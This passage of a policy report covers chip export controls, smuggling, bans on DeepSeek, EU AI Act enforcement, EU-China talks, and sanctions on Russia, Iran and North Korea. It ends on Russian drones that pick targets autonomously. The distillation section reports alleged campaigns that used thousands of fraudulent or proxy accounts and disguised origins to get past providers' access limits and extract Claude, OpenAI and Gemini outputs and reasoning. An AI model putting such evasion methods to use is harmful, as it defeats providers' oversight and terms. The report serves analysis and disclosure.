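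If the operator orders 1,000 more H200s for a Malaysian bank, the exporter needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five added countries, even though the bank has no Chinese owner. Malaysian rules also apply. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Malaysian government, under pressure from Washington, wanted to close gaps in its rules. It also reported that Singapore was prosecuting three men accused of lying about the final destination of servers sent to Malaysia.

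The developer could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 while staying below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. With 759 chips, just inside the limit, the same training would take about five months. But a model needing 10^26 operations, roughly 30 times as many as V3, would take more than 12 years. The threshold therefore blocks the largest training projects but not capable smaller models, and it does not stop a PLA contractor from renting a few hundred chips. Operators may still be more cautious than the rule requires. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

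### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 68 clusters the size of the one that could have trained V3 in two months. The range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a nuisance to the source of a large share of China's best chips.

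Criminal cases suggest that the low end is too low, at least for later years. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme in 2024 and 2025. These are allegations, and prosecutors tend to count everything that passed through a suspect company when they value a case.

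The Megaspeed investigation is larger and harder to interpret. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China. Renting was generally lawful before November 2026, but sending the chips on without a licence was not, so the company's total purchases don't show how many chips, if any, it smuggled. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have reached China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline connecting the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

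According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later complained that Commerce had acted too slowly, ABC News reported, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a clash with China.

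Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

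### A lead now or a stronger rival later

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead. Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually make China harder to restrain.

Statements by Chinese developers support Moolenaar's side. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Huawei has not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, which would be rapid growth from a low base. McGuire (2025) estimated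 in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the total computing power of Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2 percent by 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and wants to keep the controls, but his estimate rests partly on Huawei's plans for future chips.

Huawei's chip count is also a poor measure of how many chips China could have made without foreign help. Some components in Huawei's recent processors came from TSMC through the shell companies, and Huawei's suppliers have trouble making enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

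The best evidence for the critics is China's weak response to the H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit the chip. Beijing then conditionally approved some purchases, but at the end of February Nvidia said it had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in. One would expect a government desperate for computing power to buy quickly. Beijing may have been bargaining for better terms, or may have thought protecting Huawei's market was worth a delay for Chinese AI companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an interest in selling more chips, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

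China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before the American controls of October 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to help Huawei improve. Licensed sales might once have kept those companies dependent on American products, but that strategy requires Beijing's cooperation, and the H200 figures suggest that Washington can no longer rely on it.

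Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose that without controls China would have 50 units of computing power today, growing by 50 percent a year. Suppose also that with controls it has 15 units, doubling every year because of greater investment in domestic chips. The controls would then leave China with less computing power for a little over four years and more after that. Supporters think those years could be decisive, especially if AI speeds up its own development. Critics doubt that the controls reduced China's computing power that much at the start, or think that Washington is giving up lasting influence for a short delay.

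The government tests described earlier put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind in spring and summer 2026, after more than three years of controls. That is a small gap for a country with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, so the controls clearly haven't stopped China from building strong models. But nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unlimited chips. A shortage may also limit how many customers a company can serve, or how many experiments it can run, more than it limits how well the company's best model performs. On the available evidence, the controls have probably slowed China's use of AI more than they have slowed its best laboratories, and outsiders have learned very little about the PLA from them.

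Several members of Congress want tighter chip rules. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access to chips. Because the bill would create a statute, a later administration could not undo the change as easily as it could a regulation. ABC News describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, require the Commerce Department to track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

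### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Controls on Chinese models can keep American data away from Chinese companies and unreliable software out of sensitive offices, but they do not limit what the PLA can build. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, the US Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state government devices. Other states and federal bodies followed. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems.

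These bans are easiest to justify for DeepSeek's own app, which sends whatever users type, such as a draft contract, to servers in China, where the National Intelligence Law could oblige the company to share it. The risk is smaller if an American agency downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers, because no data needs to go to China. The case for a ban then depends on other concerns, such as hidden behaviour, weak safeguards or political bias. Agencies can test for some of these, though not exhaustively.

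The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go further by having a federal council list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and generally barring civilian agencies from buying or using it. The bill allows exceptions for research and testing. Without them, it would reduce transparency, because CAISI has to run Chinese models to find out what they can do.

The government's blacklists don't ban all dealings with the companies on them. Being on the Entity List makes it hard for Zhipu to buy American technology, but it doesn't prevent American businesses from downloading Zhipu's models. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. It added the internet company Tencent in January 2025, though Tencent denies being a military company. Since the end of June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts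 with companies on that list. Being listed can also scare away investors and other customers. The government publishes its listing decisions but often reveals little of the evidence for them.

### Accusations of distillation

A developer with few chips can benefit from a rival's computing power through distillation, by sending a strong model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of the terms of service, often through accounts that hide the user's identity.

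Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies allegedly concentrated on valuable skills such as reasoning, programming and tool use. For comparison, in January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train a set of smaller models, which became much better at mathematics.

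| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About a fifth |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | About 4 times |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | About 16 times |

If the figures are accurate, MiniMax and Moonshot had enough material to improve their models significantly. But some of the exchanges with Claude may have been tests, failed attempts or ordinary programming work rather than useful training examples. DeepSeek, by contrast, had carefully selected its 800,000 examples.

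In the same month, OpenAI told the House select committee that people linked to DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions by disguising where their requests came from. Moolenaar treated this as part of a wider pattern of Chinese copying and theft. His committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. Also that month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not publicly blame a Chinese company.

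That April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused organisations mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He acknowledged in his memo that the resulting models do not fully match the originals, although they can look similar on selected tests. This fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones, but ordinary training on old test questions would produce the same pattern.

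China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek's earlier denial in *Nature* concerned OpenAI's models and the training of R1 and V3, so it does not address Anthropic's later claim about Claude. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge who is right. Anthropic has the account records, the Chinese companies have the training data, and both have commercial reasons to present the facts favourably.

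The American researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation mattered as much as the accusers implied. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), he argued that DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect its models much, though the larger totals for the other two companies could have helped them more. Copied answers also cannot replace the engineering needed to train a large model, or the trial-and-error training that improves a model at tasks a computer can mark.

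Chip controls may be working better than the test results suggest if Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distilling American models. In that case, stricter access rules could widen the gap, but closing suspicious accounts will do little if most of the progress comes from the companies' own research. American companies have responded to distillation by blocking accounts and hiding much of their models' step-by-step reasoning. These defences make copying harder, but they also give independent researchers, including those who study safety, less to examine.

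## How the European Union uses market rules, economic security measures and dialogue

The European Union has a market of about 450 million people, and since August 2025 companies that launch a general-purpose AI model there have had to provide information about it. The EU has no company like Nvidia, so it can't ration computing power as Washington does. The EU and its member states also restrict some trade and research with China and talk to Beijing regularly, but none of these measures obliges China to explain how the PLA uses AI.

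### What a Chinese developer must hand over

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet counts, as does publishing weights that Europeans can download. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, which covers the models behind practically every well-known chatbot.

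The developer must normally prepare technical documentation on the model's design, training methods, data sources, computing power and energy use. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and national authorities can ask for the documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter account of what it can and can't do, and the public gets only a summary of the training content.

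Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the representative's mandate must let the AI Office deal with the representative instead of the developer and get all the required documents from the representative. A developer that appoints nobody risks a fine and could lose the right to offer its model. The lawyer Friedl (2025) points out that authorities may also fine the representative, which could make the job unattractive if the client is uncooperative.

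Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. The table draws on the Act and on Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

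| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
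| Risk tests, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The incident reports could be especially valuable because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents only to Chinese authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines as short as two days when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

However, the duty may apply to few Chinese models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and turning it into R1 took little more, so the presumption covers neither model. At the pace of V3's training, a cluster of 2,048 chips would need almost six months to reach the threshold. American chip controls make the problem worse by encouraging Chinese companies to get better results from less computing.

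The Commission can deal with this one model at a time by classifying models below the threshold on other grounds. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these include a model's number of parameters, training data and registered users. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters and may exceed the threshold anyway, depending on how many are active at one time and how much text Moonshot trained it on.

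Open weights qualify for the lighter treatment only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model without payment, as DeepSeek's usual licence does. The exemption rewards companies for releasing weights that testers can examine, but it also excuses them from documenting what testers can't learn from the weights, such as the number of chips or the origin of the data.

A company can also exclude the EU from a model's licence, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European business that puts such a model into its own product takes over the developer's duties, although it has no access to Tencent's training records.

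### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code.

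As a last resort, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. That would work well against a chatbot running on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, European users will already have copies, and an order to the developer won't delete them.

The AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and put additional questions to developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, an Austrian firm that represents AI developers in the EU and has been DeepSeek's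 representative under data protection law since May 2025. He therefore sees these requests firsthand, but he also earns money from companies' need to answer them. No Chinese company appears to have said publicly that it received a request.

The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but 高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025.

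Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These rules cover uses such as recruitment software and medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models, but the original Act gives models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, until August 2027 to comply.

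*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a confidential tool through which people who work with AI developers can report violations to the Commission. The tool could in principle reveal a failure that a Chinese company had concealed. But an employee in China would take a serious risk by reporting to a foreign regulator, so the tool is likely to work better for companies with staff in Europe.

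### Which Chinese companies have complied

No Chinese company has signed the code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and adds that xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show that a company is breaking the law, but the AI Office loses a convenient way of checking the company's work.

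The public summaries of training content are a better test because they are compulsory even for open-source models. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for these summaries within days of the start of enforcement. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. They found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models.

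The researchers may have missed some summaries. They had trouble finding even Google's and Anthropic's, which were on separate pages from the rest of the models' documentation. Western companies also left gaps. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another, and most of the summaries earned a C for transparency because they were too vague. No developer had listed the specific websites it copied. A Chinese company that began to comply at the usual Western standard would therefore reveal rather little to the public.

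Chinese law could hinder fuller compliance. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing decided that the AI Office was such a body, a company might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing the European market. But Beijing could approve the disclosure, since much of the required documentation resembles what Chinese developers already publish in their technical papers.

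### Why the Act does not reach military programmes

The AI Act's exemption for purely military and national security systems reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also calls international law the more suitable framework for military AI.

In practice, this exemption benefits European armies more than the PLA. Even without it, the Act would not cover a targeting system that a Chinese state-owned company had built for the PLA, because market rules apply only to products offered in the market, and nobody would offer that system in Europe.

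The AI Act still covers a model that has both civilian and military users. If Alibaba offers such a model in Europe, the AI Office may be able to ask how the company trained it and how it tried to prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks. The office has no power to ask which PLA units use the same model, or for what. Figures on the computing used for training could still improve estimates of China's general AI capability, but the Commission would have to keep commercially sensitive figures confidential, so outside analysts might never see them.

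### Italy, Germany and the Czech Republic act against DeepSeek

European authorities acted against DeepSeek before the AI Act's rules on models began to apply. They used data protection, consumer and cyber security law, with mixed results.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted fastest. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante found that Italians could still reach the website and that registered users could still log in. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ruled that the GDPR applied and ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

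The order lists several violations: DeepSeek had not given the authority adequate answers, its privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, it had no representative in the EU, and it stored data in China without the security that the GDPR requires. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) found that the ban was still in force a year later. By then, DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy for Europeans, acknowledging that it stored their data in China, and had named Prighter as its representative after an interim ruling by the Greek authority.

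In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers might be false. It closed the case after accepting binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). The AGCM later announced the outcome, along with those of similar cases against the French company Mistral and a service called Nova AI, in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. None of the three cases ended with a finding of infringement or a fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). DeepSeek had therefore promised to inform Italian users better while it was under an order not to process their data.

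In May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores or make its data handling comply with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the app but did not have to remove it, and they kept it in their German stores.

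The Berlin commissioner's legal argument was also open to doubt. The commissioner said DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring data to a country without equivalent protection. Christakis has argued that this misreads the GDPR, because European guidelines say that data that users send directly to a foreign company is not a "transfer" under the relevant chapter. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as a legal basis and adequate security. The Garante had relied on those requirements, so its case was stronger.

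The Czech Republic treated DeepSeek as a security threat. Its cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) on 9 July 2025 under the national Cyber Security Act. The Record reported that the agency pointed to Chinese laws that could force the company to share data, including the National Intelligence Law, and found that DeepSeek stored user data in Russia as well as China. On the same day, the government adopted a resolution that amounted to a ban on DeepSeek's products in public administration. NÚKIB (2025) said the resolution was binding on ministries and other central authorities.

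Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025) told staff and students that the Czech warning exempted security testing and DeepSeek's open-source models. A Czech laboratory could therefore still download and examine a model. This distinction is sensible, because NÚKIB's main concern was data reaching servers in China. NÚKIB's later, broader warning covered technology that sends data to China or can be controlled remotely from there. It did not ban such technology, but organisations subject to the Czech cyber security law had to include the danger in their risk analyses.

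South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did, with less force. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025, appointed a local representative, added an option to keep prompts out of training, and accepted follow-up inspections. By 28 April it was back in the app stores. Christakis and Raj think the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement helped, as did DeepSeek's commercial interest in the country. DeepSeek may simply have cared more about the Korean market than the Italian one.

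DeepSeek also had little need for European customers. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and say worldwide downloads rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. They conclude that European enforcement protected Europeans but gave the EU little influence over a company that treats Western markets as optional. This is fair for the DeepSeek app, but a company that wants to sell to European banks or carmakers has more to lose. Christakis and Raj also note that keeping DeepSeek out may have the side effect of making Europe more dependent on American AI.

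### Economic security and the division of powers

The EU's de-risking policy aims to reduce dependence on China in sensitive fields while other trade continues. In October 2023 the Commission named AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as the areas with the most urgent risks. National governments still make most of the decisions that follow from this list.

| Field | What Brussels can do | What member states decide |
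|---|---|---|
| Exports of dual-use goods | Keep a common list of controlled items | Whether to grant each licence, and whether to control more items |
| Investment outside the EU | Recommend that governments monitor it | Whether to monitor or restrict it |
| Foreign investment in the EU | Set minimum rules and give an opinion on a deal | Whether to block the deal |
| Research | Set conditions for EU grants | National grants, visas and advice to universities |
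| High-risk suppliers | Issue guidance and propose binding rules | Bans in telecoms networks and government offices |

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed items. The list mostly follows decisions by international groups of exporting countries, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement. That group decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. In an update that took effect in November 2025, the Commission added several items that Russia had held up, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment.

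Exporters may also need a licence for unlisted goods meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It is unclear how far this rule covers China, because the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, and member states interpret that declaration differently.

Europe's greatest influence over Chinese AI comes from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. It is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, and factories need these to make the most advanced chips efficiently. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. Chinese factories have instead used its older deep ultraviolet machines, exposing the same layer several times to produce finer circuits. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but Huawei's manufacturing partner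 SMIC has used it to make advanced processors.

The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more capable deep ultraviolet machines in September 2023, after American pressure. It added two older models a year later and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. It relied on Article 9 of the dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds. The EU institutions could not have ordered these measures or easily stopped them. The measures were narrow enough for trade to continue, and China still provided about 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024.

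EU policy on outbound investment is much weaker. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, going back to 2021. The review was meant to find out whether European money and expertise were helping foreign armies, and it gave no one new powers to block deals. The US Treasury, by contrast, began prohibiting some investments in Chinese AI that same month. In December 2025 negotiators agreed that every member state must screen investments into the EU in sensitive fields, but the country receiving the investment still makes the final decision.

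The EU has more direct control over research it funds. Since 2023 it has barred organisations based in China from innovation actions, the projects in its Horizon Europe research programme that are closest to commercial use. In May 2024 the member states adopted a recommendation that governments and universities check foreign partners for military links and protect sensitive results. It doesn't single out China, and universities can decide how to apply it. Military-civil fusion makes those checks difficult because a Chinese partner may not know who will use its work, or may not be allowed to say.

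The Commission wants more power over high-risk suppliers. In its 2020 guidance on 5G networks, it asked member states to restrict such suppliers, but many were slow to act against Huawei and ZTE. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow binding restrictions on suppliers from countries of concern in critical sectors. *China, EU ramp up engagement as trade chiefs meet in Beijing* (Chu and Yin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the revision as one of several measures that observers see as aimed primarily at China. Decisions at EU level would make it harder for Beijing to pressure governments one at a time, but they would also move a national security question to Brussels, which some member states may resist.

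China can retaliate, as it did against the Netherlands in autumn 2025. The Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months. Nexperia doesn't make AI chips, but the case showed how much a European measure can hurt European industry when China controls another stage of the same supply chain.

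### What the EU and China talk about

Since 2019 the EU has officially described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. China might be a partner on climate change, a competitor in electric cars, and a rival in promoting a different model of government. This lets the EU negotiate with China in one field while restricting it in another. China dislikes the word "rival" and says Europe should see it as a partner. AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

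The High-Level Digital Dialogue, which first met in 2020, has been the main official forum for the EU and China to discuss technology. At its second meeting, in Beijing in September 2023, the two sides discussed AI, data rules, online platforms and product safety, and the EU explained its plans for the AI Act. The talks dealt with regulation and included no arrangement for reporting accidents or comparing tests of dangerous capabilities.

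A newer forum, the EU-China trade and investment consultation mechanism, first met in Brussels on 29 June 2026, led by Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao. According to China Daily's *China, EU note importance of dialogue at trade consultation mechanism inaugural meeting* (2026), the two sides agreed to exchange data on trade flows and chose four subjects: the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property, and reform of the World Trade Organization. AI is not among them, and the progress the two sides noted on export controls concerned rare earths and other minerals that Europe needs from China.

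The two men met again in Beijing on 8 October. A day earlier, the European Parliament had voted by 454 to 86, with 110 abstentions, for a firmer China policy combining dialogue with more protection for European interests. Chinese experts quoted by Chu and Yin complained that the EU was negotiating and applying pressure at the same time. But the EU's three-part formula openly allows for both, and Beijing was drafting its own controls on AI exports that month.

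Participants at a round table in Hangzhou in September 2026 spoke more directly about AI safety. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), an article on the Chinese state website China.org.cn, quotes Luka Bogdan, a European delegate, as warning of unforeseeable consequences if AI got out of control. Miao Wei, a member of China's top political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks and for cooperation against AI-related crime. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups, organised the event with its Chinese counterpart. The two advisory bodies cannot commit their governments to anything and have no access to military programmes.

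Some in business see technical standards as a more practical area for cooperation. In *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (Beijing Review, 2026), Jens Eskelund argues that separate European and Chinese standards would raise companies' costs, and that the two sides should align their work in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Common ways of documenting or testing a model could make Chinese disclosures easier to compare with Western ones. These standards would again not cover military systems.

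The EU and China have not announced any official channel specifically for military AI or for accidents involving frontier models. Diplomats may raise military AI in broader arms control talks, but the forums described here deal with commerce, regulation and social questions. One reason is that the Commission can discuss market rules for the whole EU, while member states control their own armies and most intelligence work. Beijing also has less reason to discuss military AI with Brussels than with Washington, whose forces it might have to fight.

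### How the European approach differs from the American one

The European Union mainly wants to protect people in Europe from unsafe products and to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off, so its officials concentrate on what China sells. American officials concentrate on what China can buy, because their main aim is to keep China's AI behind their own. The EU's AI Act also applies to American companies, which makes it harder for the Chinese government to dismiss as an attempt to hold China back.

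The EU's AI Office can legally require the developers of many models on the European market to explain how they made them. The United States has no equivalent power, though CAISI can test a Chinese model once it has a copy. CAISI's testing has so far produced far more public evidence about Chinese AI, because it needs no cooperation from the developer and CAISI publishes the scores. The European powers are only a few months old, and their value will depend on whether the AI Office uses them against a developer that ignores its questions.

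The two also differ in how much a Chinese company loses by refusing. A developer that loses access to Nvidia's chips has trouble training its next model, while one that loses access to the European market can still operate at home and in much of the rest of the world. ASML gives Europe a comparable hold over China's chip industry, but the Dutch government controls the export licences and has mostly used them in line with American policy. The EU can't easily offer to relax those controls in exchange for Chinese openness about AI, because Brussels, The Hague and probably Washington would all have to agree.

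Such agreement is not close. President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation of AI. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security anyway (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

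## Russia, Iran and North Korea: sanctions with little dialogue

The United States and the EU restrict some trade with China but still negotiate with it, whereas their policy on AI in Russia, Iran and North Korea consists almost entirely of pressure. These three countries were well behind the United States and China in AI before the strictest sanctions began, so sanctions can't fully explain why they lag. Their programmes show what a government can still build after losing legal access to Western chips, and how much outsiders can learn about that work with few official contacts.

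### What the sanctions cover

Western governments didn't design most of these sanctions with AI in mind. They cover the cheap processors, memory and cameras in drones as well as the chips in data centres.

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and components | American and EU bans on most advanced electronics since 2022 | Long-standing American embargo; EU ban on drone parts since 2023 | UN ban on machinery and electrical equipment since 2017 |
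| Examples of listed organisations | Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology; Skoltech, a research university (US, 2022) | Shahed Aviation Industries, a drone maker (EU, 2022) | Chinyong, which places IT workers abroad (US, 2023) |
| Cloud and AI services | American ban on cloud services for business and design software since 2024; EU ban on access to AI models and high-performance computing since 2025 | American embargo, with exceptions for ordinary internet communication | American embargo |

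The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips also applies to all three countries. But none of these measures stops a Russian engineer from downloading open-weight models. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar (2026) found that Russian developers adapt Western models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use.

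### Russian drones

Russia's military AI is the best documented of the three because Ukrainian forces recover drones that crash or fail to explode. Bondar compared what Ukrainian specialists found in them with Russian policy documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The most common use of AI is simple target tracking. The operator of a Molniya, a small winged drone made of foam and plywood, picks a target on the video feed. Software follows the target's shape and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It doesn't need to identify the shape as a tank or a lorry. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

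Another drone, the V2U, probably looks for targets by itself. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in images. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of contacting an operator, which is strong evidence that they flew without one.

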